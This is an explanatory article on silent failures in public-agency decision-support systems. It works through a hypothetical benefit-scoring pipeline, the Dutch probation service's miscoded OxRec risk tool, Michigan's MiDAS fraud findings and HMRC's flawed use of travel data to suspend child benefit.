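# Silent failures in AI decision-support systems used by public agencies: faults, corrupted inputs, security breaches, and how they are detected and contained

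## What is a silent failure in an AI decision-support system?

A silent failure in a decision-support system is a wrong output that looks normal and triggers no error message or alarm. The cause may be a programming mistake, a bad or missing record, a hardware defect, or a person who has tampered with the system. Public agencies use these systems to help with decisions such as who receives a benefit, whom to investigate for fraud and which prisoners to release. The software gives an official a score, a flag, a ranking or a written summary to use in the decision. In some agencies the output takes effect before any official has looked at it.

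The simplest of these systems are fixed formulas. Experts choose the questions and the points for each answer, and the software adds up the points. STATIC-99R, a questionnaire for estimating whether a male sex offender will reoffend, works this way. Other systems use weights that researchers estimated from past cases. The Dutch probation service uses one such system, OxRec, to predict reoffending from thirteen personal characteristics, and coding errors distorted its predictions from 2018 onwards. Larger machine-learning models have too many weights for a person to read through. Language models generate text, and an agency can use one to summarize a long case file in one page.

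People disagree about where on this range "AI" begins. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security, in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-risk use of algorithms"), classes OxRec as an AI system under the European Union's AI Act but excludes STATIC-99R, because people devised STATIC-99R's calculation rules. The probation service had argued that OxRec is not AI either, since it does not keep learning while in use. The label makes little difference to silent failure, because a points formula and a language model both depend on records from elsewhere and can both turn a wrong record into a plausible output.

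### One claim through the pipeline

A pipeline is the chain of steps that carries records from their source, through calculation, to the output an official sees. In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker earns $400 a week, pays $750 a month in rent and applies for housing support. The agency checks such claims for undeclared income, on the theory that a person whose rent is high for her known income may have unreported earnings.

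The source records are her employer's payroll file and her tenancy agreement. Every night the agency's computers copy the payroll file across and match it to open claims by name and date of birth. The software then works out the calculated inputs, meaning quantities that the formula needs but that no record contains. Her monthly income is $400 × 52 ÷ 12, or $1,733, and her rent divided by that income is 0.43. A formula turns the ratio into a score, with a ceiling of 100:

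score = 10 + 40 × (monthly rent ÷ monthly income)

She scores 27. The agency has set the system to flag claims for investigation when they score above 60, so the official sees a 27 and no flag. The official approves the claim and the agency starts paying.

Now suppose the payroll file holds her earnings in one field (400) and the pay period in another (W, for weekly). Real datasets also split quantities this way. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) describes a family survey in which one variable records how long a father has been looking for work and another records whether the unit is days, weeks, months or years. In the invented agency, an update to the copying program drops the pay-period field, and the calculation defaults to monthly.

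| Stage | Correct run | Pay period lost |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | $400 weekly; rent $750 monthly | $400 weekly; rent $750 monthly |
| Transfer and matching | 400, weekly | 400, period blank |
| Calculated inputs | Monthly income $1,733; ratio 0.43 | Monthly income $400; ratio 1.88 |
| Formula | 27 | 85 |
| Threshold of 60 | Below | Above |
| Display | 27, no flag | 85, possible undeclared income |
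| Official | Approves the claim | Opens an investigation |
| Action | Payment starts | Agency withholds payment |

No step in the right-hand column would make the software stop. The number 400 is valid and would be a believable monthly wage for someone with a few hours' work. *RITE* (2026), a study of language-model agents in online retail, likewise treats an error as silent when the output has a valid format but wrong content and the program raises no exception (the signal software gives when it cannot continue normally). The flag also makes sense to the investigator, because a tenant who pays $750 in rent out of $400 in income does call for an explanation.

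The defect is also far from where anyone could notice it. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) lists six recurring classes of pipeline failure, including changes in what a source system puts into a field, and reports that the symptom usually appears several steps downstream of the cause. Here the symptom appears on an investigator's desk, while the defect is in a copying program that the investigator has probably never heard of.

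A food-aid case from West Virginia is similar to the invented one, although a caseworker made the mistake and no AI was involved. According to the West Virginia Office of Inspector General Board of Review's *Decision of State Hearing Officer* (2025), the household reported wages that were paid twice a month. The agency counted $1,330.40 as the monthly total instead of the correct $3,059.92, and paid $802 a month in benefits from April 2023. In September the household returned a form that already listed the $1,330.40, reporting no change, and the benefit rose to $861 based on the same wrong income. A supervisor found the mistake in February 2024 and cut the benefit to $246. The correction was also wrong, because it treated the wages as arriving every two weeks. The agency then demanded $6,639 back. The hearing officer agreed that the household owed a repayment, even though the agency had caused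 the error, but ordered that the amount be recalculated.

How a wrong figure harms someone depends on what it is used for. An income figure that is too low makes the warehouse worker look dishonest in a fraud check. In a benefit calculation, such a figure made a family look poorer than it was and left the family with a debt.

### Fault, wrong output and harmful decision

In the invented case, the fault is the dropped field, the wrong output is the 85, and the harmful decision is to withhold the payment. Computer engineers have long separated a defect from its effects. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the cause of an error, an error as a wrong state inside the system, and a failure as the event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. A fault that is not currently producing an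 error is "dormant". This sequence ends when the user receives the output. In a public agency there is one more step, in which a person or an automatic rule acts on that output.

The chain can stop at any step. For a claimant whose employer pays monthly, the default setting happens to be right, so the fault stays dormant. A tenant who earns $400 a week and pays only $200 in rent scores 30 when she should score 15. That score is wrong but still below the threshold, so her claim goes through. An investigator who asks the warehouse worker for a payslip before doing anything else will see the word "weekly" and close the case, having lost an hour's work.

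That last safeguard only helps if the check comes before the action. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) examines a 2025 rollout in which HM Revenue & Customs, the British tax authority, suspended child benefit as soon as it opened an enquiry. A family could therefore lose income before it had proved its eligibility.

Distinguishing the three also prevents mistakes in counting and repair. The number of wrong scores will usually exceed the number of people whom the agency treated wrongly, and the number of complaints may be much lower than either. Restoring the pay-period field repairs the fault, but the 85s already on file and the withheld payments remain until the agency corrects them.

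### Outages, silence and the three security properties

If the nightly payroll transfer had stopped altogether, the agency would have had an outage. Screens would have shown blanks, staff would have called the help desk, and someone would have started on a repair that morning. With only the pay period missing, the screens fill up as usual and investigators have plenty to do. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, reports that conventional monitoring tracks response times, error rates and whether a service is running, and that a machine-learning system can do well on all of these while its predictions get worse.

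The detection delay is the time between the first wrong output and the discovery of the fault. In West Virginia it was almost eleven months, from the caseworker's calculation in mid-March 2023 to the supervisor's discovery the following February. The delay is short during an outage because people notice the missing output, but a silent failure goes undetected until someone compares an output with something outside the system, such as a payslip. Each new case in the meantime may add another wrong decision.

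Researchers use the term in different ways. Avižienis and colleagues reserve "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all, and call a wrong service without a warning an "unsignaled failure". More recent work on machine learning, including the review by Naveed and colleagues, applies "silent" to harmful behaviour that causes no explicit software error. A failure can also be silent when a warning exists but nobody can act on it, because a warning in an unopened log file protects a claimant no better than no warning. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of 22 incidents in one language-model system, counted at least 28 occasions on which an error signal existed somewhere in the system but never reached a human in a usable form. New cases kept appearing at a roughly constant rate even as defences were added. The study covers only one system, so it is weak evidence of how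 often this happens elsewhere.

Security specialists classify what can go wrong by three properties. Confidentiality means that nobody reads or copies information without permission. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters the data, code or settings. Availability means that the system is ready when people need it. If a thief copies the warehouse worker's file, she is harmed, but her score is still 27. If the server goes down, she has no score. Integrity matters most for the correctness of outputs because, of the three, only its loss can change her score to 85.

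An integrity problem can occur without an attacker. Avižienis and colleagues define integrity as the absence of improper alterations, and in security they narrow "improper" to "unauthorized". The lost pay period is an integrity problem only in the general sense, because an authorised update caused it. It also shows how availability and integrity can conflict. A program that halts on every blank field would delay thousands of claims, so programmers supply a default value to keep it running, and the program then produces a wrong score instead of visibly stopping.

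### Malfunction or poor design

A system malfunctions when it departs from what its designers specified. The invented agency specified monthly income, but the program used weekly income. A system can also do exactly what its designers specified and still predict poorly. Perhaps most tenants with high rent and low wages get help from a relative, so the ratio is a poor indicator of undeclared income. Then the warehouse worker's score of 27, though correctly calculated, would be as uninformative as anyone else's, and debugging would not improve it. A programmer can repair a malfunction and rerun the affected cases, but a poor predictor needs better data or a different formula, or has to be retired.

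The boundary is not always clear, because the specification may itself be wrong. Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for elderly and disabled people with few resources, ends when a recipient's assets rise above a limit. Weil and Rieke, in *How an SSI eligibility system wrongfully terminated benefits*, describe what happened when the first of the month fell on a weekend or holiday. The system paid the benefit early, counted the early payment as part of the recipient's assets, and ended the benefit because the total was over the limit. Thousands of people lost payments this way. The New York Legal Assistance Group sued in 2018 and settled two years later, and the Social Security Administration had to change the system to prevent automatic terminations. (Weil and Rieke's organisation, Upturn, helped the plaintiffs with the technical analysis.)

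It seems reasonable to treat this case as a silent failure, because the output was wrong by the benefit's own rules and most recipients had trouble even recognising the error. Paying early before a holiday and counting money in the bank as an asset are both sensible rules, and the programmers may have coded them faithfully. If so, the system worked as designed, but the design left out the case in which one rule triggers the other. The system's purpose was to pay eligible people, and it stopped paying them. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a specification fault. They judge a failure against the function a system is meant to perform, whatever its written description says, and concede that such failures "can be subjective and disputable".

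### Calibration and AUC

Two measures describe how well a score predicts, and a fault can damage either one without touching the other.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and what happens. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* gives the example of 100 people who each have a predicted 20% chance of reoffending. If the predictions are well calibrated, about 20 of them will reoffend. If only 10 do, the system has overestimated the risk for this group.

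AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a score ranks cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half. For example, in a set of five claims, two involve undeclared income and score 80 and 50, and three are honest and score 60, 40 and 20. Pairing each dishonest claim with each honest one gives six pairs. The 80 is higher than all three honest scores, and the 50 is higher than two of them, so the ranking is right in five of the six pairs and the AUC is 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means the score tends to rank cases backwards. The Dutch inspectorate labels values from 0.6 to 0.7 "limited" and those from 0.7 to 0.8 "reasonable".

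Suppose a fault cuts all five scores in half. The order is unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.83, but any probabilities that officials read off the scores are now far too low. An agency that tracks only the AUC would miss this fault. Suppose instead that the lost pay period raises one honest claimant's score from 40 to 90 and leaves the other four unchanged. The ranking is then right in only three of the six pairs, and the AUC drops to 0.5.

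Both measures require known outcomes. To check a prediction of reoffending within two years, an evaluator needs records of people whom the system scored at least two years ago, so those records will not show a fault that began last month.

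## How can a coding error distort every score for years?

In the housing example, the missing pay period distorted only the scores of tenants with weekly wages. A mistake in the formula can affect everyone the system scores, even if their records are accurate. This happened at the Dutch probation service from 2018 onwards.

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people. Each time they do, they must fill in the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec), which they did more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The officer enters thirteen characteristics, such as age, income, drug use and earlier violent crime. OxRec then calculates the probability that the person will reoffend within one year and within two. It does this separately for offences of any kind ("general reoffending") and for violent offences, and labels the risk of each. For general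 reoffending, "medium" starts at 30% and "high" at 50%. For violent reoffending, they start at 10% and 30%.

The software copies the results into the officer's advice, which is how they reach the court. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* found 97 published rulings that mention an OxRec estimate, always the one for general reoffending. For the same report, inspectors examined in 2025 how the probation service had programmed OxRec and found three faults. They concluded from the version history, code and design document that all three had been there since 2018.

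### From thirteen answers to a percentage

Researchers at Oxford built OxRec, a tool that predicts reoffending, with data on Swedish prisoners. Before adopting it, the Dutch probation service asked them to test it on Dutch offenders. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) reports the test, which used two years of reoffending data on 9,072 people released from Dutch prisons and 6,329 offenders who had not come from prison. The Swedish version predicted far more reoffending than occurred, so the researchers adjusted it and published separate formulas for the two groups. Within two years, 44% of the prisoners had committed a new offence, compared with 28% of the non-prisoners.

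Both formulas have the same shape:

risk = 1 − S^exp(c × total)

The total is the sum of a person's parameters, which are fixed numbers assigned to characteristics. Drug use, for example, raises the total, and being a woman lowers it. S is the predicted share of people with a total of zero who will not reoffend, and c is a correction that shrinks the Swedish parameters to fit Dutch data. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

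For general reoffending within two years, S is 0.4450 and c is 0.8604 in the prisoner formula, and S is 0.5612 and c is 0.7741 in the non-prisoner formula. If someone's total is zero, exp(0) is 1 and the risk is 1 − S, which gives 55.5% for a prisoner and 43.9% for a non-prisoner. A positive total makes the exponent greater than 1. Because S is less than 1, raising it to a higher power gives a smaller number, so the risk goes up.

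### The three faults

The most damaging fault was that the program applied the prisoner formula to people who had not been detained, and the non-prisoner formula to people who had. In the example with a total of zero, a person who has never been in prison gets 55.5% instead of 43.9% and is labelled high instead of medium. A long-term prisoner with the same total is labelled medium instead of high.

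The program also counted anyone who had been in detention for less than six months as non-detained, although they should get the prisoner formula. It therefore picked the formula stored as the one for non-prisoners. Because the two formulas were swapped, this was actually the prisoner formula, so these people got the right one by accident. This is why the inspectors write that the six-month fault had no further consequences for this group.

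It also made the swap risky to repair. Correcting the swap without changing the six-month rule would have given short-term prisoners the wrong formula for the first time, and they made up 76% of all prisoners in the sample of Fazel and colleagues. In its response to the inspectors, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the Dutch justice ministry told parliament that the probation service had fixed the swap in the autumn of 2025. The ministry also mentioned "some adjustments" but did not name the six-month rule among them.

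The remaining fault was in the calculation of general reoffending, where the programmers had entered the parameter for drug use as 0.512 instead of 0.571. A drug user's total was therefore 0.059 too low. In the original Swedish formula, which has no c, this would multiply the exponent by e^(−0.059), or about 0.94. The Dutch formulas shrink the difference first, so the multiplier is e^(−0.8604 × 0.059), or about 0.951, in the prisoner formula and about 0.955 in the other.

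That cuts the exponent, not the risk, by 5%. For a drug user whose total should be zero, the prisoner formula gives 1 − 0.4450^0.951, or 53.7%, instead of the correct 55.5%. The table shows the combinations for this invented person, assuming the correct total is zero under either formula.

| Version of the program | Detained for six months or more | Never detained |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55.5%, high | 43.9%, medium |
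| Wrong drug parameter only | 53.7%, high | 42.4%, medium |
| Swapped formulas only | 43.9%, medium | 55.5%, high |
| Both faults | 42.4%, medium | 53.7%, high |

The wrong drug parameter can lower the estimate of general reoffending by at most about two percentage points, whatever the person's other characteristics. It changes a label only for drug users already close to a cutoff. The swap changes the same hypothetical person's estimate by almost twelve points. For someone who has never been detained, the two faults shift the estimate in opposite directions, so correcting only the drug parameter would have made this person's score slightly less accurate.

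### How many scores were wrong?

To measure how far off the scores were, the inspectors simulated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the risk for each one twice, once with the correct formulas and parameters and once as the probation service had been doing it. The service's predicted probability was never exactly right, although in some cases the error rounded to zero.

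| Share of simulated combinations | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Probability too low | 75%, by 4.9 points on average | 58%, by 1 point on average |
| Probability too high | 25%, by 6.2 points on average | 42%, by 0.8 points on average |
| Largest errors | More than 15 points | About 5 points |
| Risk category correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Risk category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
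| Risk category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The error affected predictions of violent reoffending less because the two formulas for it give closer results. With a total of zero, the prisoner formula gives a 21.9% risk of a violent offence within two years and the non-prisoner formula gives 18.3%. Both are in the medium range, so swapping the formulas does not change the label.

The simulation contains no real cases, so its 21% of wrong categories cannot be applied to the 43,500 assessments a year to estimate that about 9,000 people were mislabelled. The annex that describes the method mentions no weighting, so a combination of answers that officers see every week apparently counts as much as one they never see. For example, half of the simulated people use drugs simply because the question has two possible answers. In the Dutch sample of Fazel and colleagues, the share was 30% among prisoners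 and 16% among non-prisoners.

Weighting the simulation could even reverse the inspectors' conclusion that a correct OxRec would usually have given a higher risk. The swap lowered scores only for people who had been detained for six months or more, and it raised them for people who had never been detained. Three of the four answers to OxRec's question about length of detention are periods of six months or longer, so long-term prisoners must make up a large part of the simulation. The Dutch sample, however, contained 1,962 of them, against 6,329 non-prisoners. If the probation service's current clients resemble that sample, the swap raised about three scores for every one it lowered.

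This argument is rough, because the sample dates from 2011 and 2012 and other defects, including the drug parameter, pulled scores down. Still, it is a reason to doubt that OxRec mostly underestimated risk in practice. The inspectors did not run both versions on the probation service's own files, which would be needed to find out. They also did not examine how far the wrong scores had influenced officers' advice or judges' sentences.

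The fault led to wrong estimates in 21% of cases, but public accounts were less precise. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), put the figure at "approximately a quarter". DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time".

The simulation only compared the faulty OxRec with a correct one, which is itself often wrong, so it does not show that OxRec predicts correctly the other 80% of the time. Among the prisoners in the Dutch validation whose risk the adjusted formula put above 50%, about 60% reoffended within two years. The other 40% were also labelled "high" but did not reoffend in that time, and no coding error was involved.

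### Coding faults and design choices

Besides the three coding faults, the 21% also covers what the inspectors call methodological defects, meaning ways the probation service's OxRec departed from the original by choice or for lack of data. The inspectors did not publish a separate figure for each, so it is unclear how many categories fixing the code would have corrected.

Two variables are missing from the Dutch version. One is severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch data contained nothing on this, so the formula treats everyone as free of such illness, and an officer who knows that someone has one has no field to record it. Severe mental illness raises the predicted risk in the original version, so people with such an illness get a score that is too low.

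The other missing variable is migration background. The probation service left it out because using it would have been direct discrimination, contrary to the first article of the Dutch constitution. Instead, the Dutch version gives everyone 30.75% of the parameter for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. For general reoffending the full parameter is −0.1275, so a migration background lowered the predicted risk in the original formula. The Dutch version subtracts 0.039 from everyone's total. For a person with a migration background, the total is therefore 0.088 higher than under the original formula, a bigger shift than the wrong drug parameter causes.

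The inspectors counted the omission of both variables among the departures from correct use, which suggests that the version they treated as correct still included migration background. If so, part of the error measured in the simulation would be the difference from a version that the probation service could not lawfully have used.

The service also changed what the questions mean. In the Swedish data, people counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month. The Dutch version also counts volunteers and parents who look after their children, and gives them the parameter that researchers had estimated for paid workers. Definitions differ for eleven of the thirteen variables. Some of the changes date from the validation study, which was limited to what the Dutch files contained. For example, it used a note that someone was "drinking a lot" as a proxy for an alcohol disorder.

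Whether these departures are errors depends on what the tool is used for. Fazel and colleagues reasoned that a constant added to everyone's total stops mattering once the baseline risk has been updated, and after their adjustment the predicted number of offences matched the observed number. They saw no need to re-estimate the individual parameters. The inspectors answer that leaving out variables in this way is normal when calculating risks for a whole population, but produces errors when an officer scores one person. The parameters also depend on each other, so removing or redefining a variable should change all the other parameters.

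The inspectors thought the proper remedy was to retrain OxRec by estimating every parameter again from Dutch data. The service could have done this during the validation, or later with the cases it had collected since 2018.

The inspectors seem to have the stronger argument about individual advice, because a match between totals doesn't help a court dealing with a psychotic defendant. It is less clear how much retraining would have improved accuracy. OxRec's AUC fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in the Netherlands. Fazel and colleagues accept that the changed definitions may have contributed, but differences between the two groups of offenders may have contributed too.

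Seena Fazel, who led OxRec's development, told NL Times (2026) by email that the flawed predictions were "the result of errors in how the software was implemented within the local system", and that he and the other original developers had no part in this. The published formulas support him on the three coding faults. They assign the right numbers to prisoners and non-prisoners, and the drug parameter of 0.571 comes from the researchers' own publication.

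His answer does not cover the rest of the 21%. The Dutch formulas that he and his colleagues published and recommended for use contain the Swedish parameters and the constant for migration background, and they omit the variable for severe mental illness. He and his colleagues had also advised using more precise definitions in practice. The inspectors limited their conclusions to how the probation service used OxRec and did not judge OxRec's scientific quality.

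### Why nobody noticed for seven years

The inspectors told the probation service's management about their first findings in July 2025, about seven years after the service began using OxRec. Nothing on an officer's screen would have looked odd during that time, because a score of 54% is as believable as 42%. Officers also could not see the parameters, so they could not tell which characteristic had produced a high score.

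Probation officers also had little chance of learning from experience, because they often never hear whether a person they assessed has reoffended. Even if someone had collected the outcomes, the AUC for never-detained people would not have revealed the swap, because both formulas rank them in the same order. A calibration check would have exposed it, because the predicted reoffending in the group would have been well above the actual figure. The service had no routine for repeating the validation, and the first people it scored in 2018 would not have had two years of outcomes until 2020.

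The number of "high" labels could have revealed the error sooner. Fazel and colleagues had considered the "high" category of no use for non-prisoners because very few of them had a predicted risk of general reoffending above 50%. Under the swapped formulas, many more never-detained people should have ended up in that category. Someone who knew the validation study and counted the labels after a few months might have asked why there were so many.

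But it was nobody's job to do so. Three separate organisations carry out probation work in the Netherlands, and *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* reports that no single person or body among them was responsible for maintaining the algorithms. Knowledge about them was scattered, advice was ad hoc, and there were too few software tests to catch a wrong implementation. OxRec's formulas and parameters had been public since early 2019, so outsiders could examine them, but the faults were in the probation service's own program.

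The same officers also use three questionnaires for male sex offenders, including STATIC-99R, and the inspectors found no coding faults in them. Their points formulas are much simpler to program, and officers can see the points for every question, so anyone who doubts a result can check the addition by hand.

Even so, the software could not calculate the combined score that the manuals require when an officer uses more than one of the questionnaires. The programmers had never built that function, so officers have to combine the results themselves. A missing function is easier to notice than a wrong parameter because the officer has to work around it.

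### A coded rule in Michigan

A coded rule can do similar damage in a fraud check. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, and for almost two years the agency let it issue fraud findings against claimants, many without human review. Claimants who sued the state described a rule that spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter.

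Suppose a man earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses his job and claims benefits for the remaining eight. His employer correctly reports $6,500 for the quarter. Spread evenly over thirteen weeks, that is $500 a week, so he appears to have hidden income in the eight weeks for which he truthfully reported no earnings.

Every figure in this example is accurate, so checking the employer's records would not have helped him. If the employer had typed $65,000 by mistake, the bad record would have harmed one claimant, and correcting it would have cleared him. The averaging rule can harm anyone who works for part of a quarter and claims benefits for the rest, until someone changes the rule.

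The state later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and concluded that some 93% were wrong. That figure does not distinguish errors caused by the averaging rule from those caused by bad records or by a procedure under which people who did not answer the agency's questions in time could be found guilty by default.

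## How do wrong or missing records become wrong decisions?

Michigan's averaging rule turned accurate earnings into false fraud findings. A correct formula can do the same kind of harm when a record is wrong, out of date or missing. Software can easily check that a date is valid or an income is not negative. It needs a second source of information to check that the income belongs to this claimant and is still current, and many calculations run without one.

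All the examples in this table are hypothetical.

| What happens to the record | Example |
|---|---|
| A missing value becomes zero | An employer files late, and the software treats a full-time worker as having no income. |
| A transfer cuts a file short | Copying stops at a row limit, and the people at the bottom of the list vanish from the system. |
| The copy is stale | A tenant clears her rent arrears on Monday, but the software reads last month's copy. |
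| Two people share one record | The software joins two men with the same name and birthday, and one acquires the other's conviction. |
| A field changes meaning | Code 3 used to mean "retired", but after an update at the source it means "dismissed". |
| An event leaves a record in one direction only | A border database contains a claimant's flight out but not her ferry trip home. |

Most databases can store blanks and zeros as different values, but programmers often make zero the default for a blank field. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, database queries that wrongly returned zero distorted the scores of a child-welfare tool. A false zero is hard to spot because many people have no earnings or no convictions, and for them zero is correct.

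Two agencies that don't share an identity number have to match people on details such as name, date of birth and address. Software that requires an exact match misses a woman who changed her surname, so she appears to have no history. Accepting near matches reduces these misses but sometimes merges the records of different people.

### Test results that fell off a spreadsheet

A truncated file can be especially hard to notice, because the people it leaves out may not know they should have been on a list. In autumn 2020 Public Health England, then the national public health agency, gathered positive COVID-19 tests from laboratories and passed them to contact tracers, who warned the people each patient had met. The agency loaded the results into an old Excel format that holds about 65,000 rows, and each patient took up several rows. Once a sheet was full, it left out any further cases. Between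 25 September and 2 October, 15,841 cases went missing. Patients still received their own results, but the tracers did not know about these patients and so did not warn their contacts promptly.

The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber used the accident to measure how well contact tracing works. By chance, some parts of England had lost many more cases than others, so the two could compare how the epidemic developed in each. They associated the error with more than 125,000 additional infections and over 1,500 additional deaths. That estimate assumes the areas were otherwise alike. No AI was involved, and the tracers could have handled the missing cases normally if they had received them in time.

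### Departures without returns

British families can generally receive child benefit only while they live in the United Kingdom. After the first claim, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) may hear nothing more from a family until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after a move abroad. HMRC originally estimated the loss at £10 million to £30 million a year. In 2021 it began talks with the Home Office, the interior ministry, about using travel records to find these families. The National Audit Office reconstructed what followed in its June 2026 report.

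The travel records come mainly from passenger details that airlines and other carriers must send before a journey, so they record who intended to travel. Britain does not collect border-control data on people leaving, and the systems from which the Home Office shares data hold none on people arriving. The Home Office looked for claimants whose travel records put them outside the country for 12 weeks or longer. These absences were inferred from a departure record and the lack of a matching return.

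The recorded departure could be false. Someone who cancels shortly before a flight may still have a departure record, and because she never takes the flight home, no return record follows. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*, an article by one of the news outlets that exposed the problem, describes a mother who missed a trip to Portugal in October 2023 because a serious illness put her in intensive care. HMRC stopped her benefit two years later. Another mother's work trip to Mexico fell through, and she never checked in for the flight. When she rang HMRC, it had no information about three journeys she had made since.

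The record of a return journey could also be missing. HMRC's exercise used only flight data, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel could appear to still be abroad. So could a family that flew out of Belfast, flew back to Dublin and drove across the land border.

A few records seem to have belonged to someone else. GB News' *HMRC warning* quotes a childminder who lost her benefit over a supposed trip to Spain, although she had no passport. HMRC had given the Home Office each claimant's name, date of birth, address and National Insurance number. Airlines do not ask passengers for a National Insurance number, so the matching probably relied heavily on names and dates of birth. Her record could have been merged with another person's, but the cause is not public.

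### The pilot and the base rate

HMRC knew that the travel data could not establish where someone lived, and it designed a pilot with further checks. Between March and December 2024, it sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been away for 12 weeks or longer. HMRC excluded 79 of them for reasons such as death or government service abroad.

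Experienced staff then looked up the rest in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. They removed another 527 people who showed signs of still being employed in Britain. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the country. It concluded that 2,245 of them, or 61%, were ineligible. The rate in HMRC's other child benefit enquiries was 50%, so it regarded the pilot as a success.

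HMRC ended the benefit of anyone who failed to reply, so the 61% may include eligible parents who had not emigrated but did not open the letter or could not gather the documents.

Even in the pilot, 1,411 eligible families temporarily lost their payments. The payroll check had cleared another 527. Together, these 1,938 cases were false flags, meaning they should not have looked suspicious. They made up 46% of the 4,183 matches that HMRC investigated, although the travel data had raised no suspicion about 98% of the sample.

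Record matching can classify most claimants correctly and still produce mostly false flags, because emigrants are rare. Suppose that 5,000 of 1,000,000 claimants have emigrated and the matching finds them all, but 1% of the other 995,000 are wrongly flagged because they lack a return record. The matching then produces 9,950 false flags and 5,000 true ones, so two thirds of all flags are false even though 99% of claimants were classified correctly.

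If m of N claimants have emigrated and the matching wrongly flags a share e of the others, then:

share of flags that are false = e(N − m) ÷ [e(N − m) + m]

If there are 20,000 emigrants instead of 5,000 and the error rate stays at 1%, the false share drops from 67% to 33%. If there are still 5,000 emigrants but better records cut the error rate to 0.1%, the false share drops to 17%.

The invented 1% is close to the pilot's rate. If 2,245 people in the sample were ineligible, the matching wrongly flagged 1,938 of the other 197,755, or 0.98%. A smaller share of flags were wrong than in the example because more of the sample, about 1.1%, was ineligible.

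A second check can raise the share of flags that are true. If payroll records clear half of the 9,950 residents in the example and none of the emigrants, 4,975 false flags remain and about half of the remaining flags are true. This works because the two sources fail for different reasons. Whether a family takes a ferry or a plane doesn't affect whether an employer reports wages. However, parents who are self-employed or not working would remain under suspicion because they have no employer to report wages.

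### What changed in the rollout

HMRC had planned to use tax-credit staff with experience of such enquiries for the larger exercise, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. The payroll check requires judgement, since an occupational pension is not evidence of a job and a company director's salary is weak evidence of living in Britain. HMRC thought these judgements were too difficult for new staff. At a workshop in May 2025, staff working on the exercise moved the check from the start of the enquiry to the end, although payments still stopped at the start.

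The Home Office data also changed in a way HMRC had not planned, covering possible absences over the previous five years instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. A match could now mean an apparent long absence that had ended years ago, and some of the matched parents were claiming for children born after the supposed absence. The proportion of claimants who matched stayed about the same, so HMRC discovered the longer period only after the rollout had begun.

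HMRC also asked for more evidence. In the pilot, claimants answered 14 questions. In the rollout, HMRC sent an untested 14-page form with 73 questions to anyone who had travelled to a country in the European Economic Area. Parents who did not answer could lose the benefit, so the harder form made a false flag more likely to end in a wrong termination.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment. Staff removed some cases beforehand, such as claimants who had died, but without the payroll check they had little evidence that could contradict a travel record that looked convincing.

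Internal documents give a mixed picture of how well officials understood the risk. According to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*, officials did not meaningfully question whether the travel data were incomplete, and they believed that appeals could deal with errors. The National Audit Office found, however, that HMRC knew about several limitations. In its assessment before the rollout, HMRC accepted that the exercise would catch some eligible families, but predicted only a "small additional administrational burden" for them.

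### About ten weeks to discovery

At the start of August 2025, HMRC began opening a few hundred enquiries a week, and in mid-September it sped up. Claimants had a month to reply, so by then the deadline had passed for only about the first thousand families, and HMRC had few results to learn from. By the end of October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

HMRC tracked results such as losses prevented and claims found ineligible, but it had no direct measure of what happened to eligible families. Complaints about child benefit as a whole did not rise, but telephone calls rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 1,131 two weeks later. HMRC had expected more calls because it was opening more cases, but calls also rose as a share of active enquiries, from 4% to 13%.

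HMRC recognised the problem in mid-October, as calls continued to climb and journalists and members of parliament took up individual cases. The detection delay was about ten weeks. HMRC did not stop opening new enquiries until the end of the month, and it opened 5,240 in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week.

### How many of the families were eligible?

HMRC's chief executive gave the latest count in a letter to parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). As of 27 July 2026, about 14,400 claimants had proved eligible and 9,300 ineligible, and around 100 cases remained open. HMRC had therefore suspended roughly three eligible families for every two ineligible ones.

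HMRC's earlier figures were quite different. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reported that HMRC was counting more than 17,000 legitimate claimants at the turn of the year. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises the letter in which HMRC corrected its numbers, which had included cases that staff had assessed but never opened as enquiries. In the same letter, HMRC raised the number of Northern Irish cases from 346 to about 800.

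| Date of count | Source | Eligible | Ineligible | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
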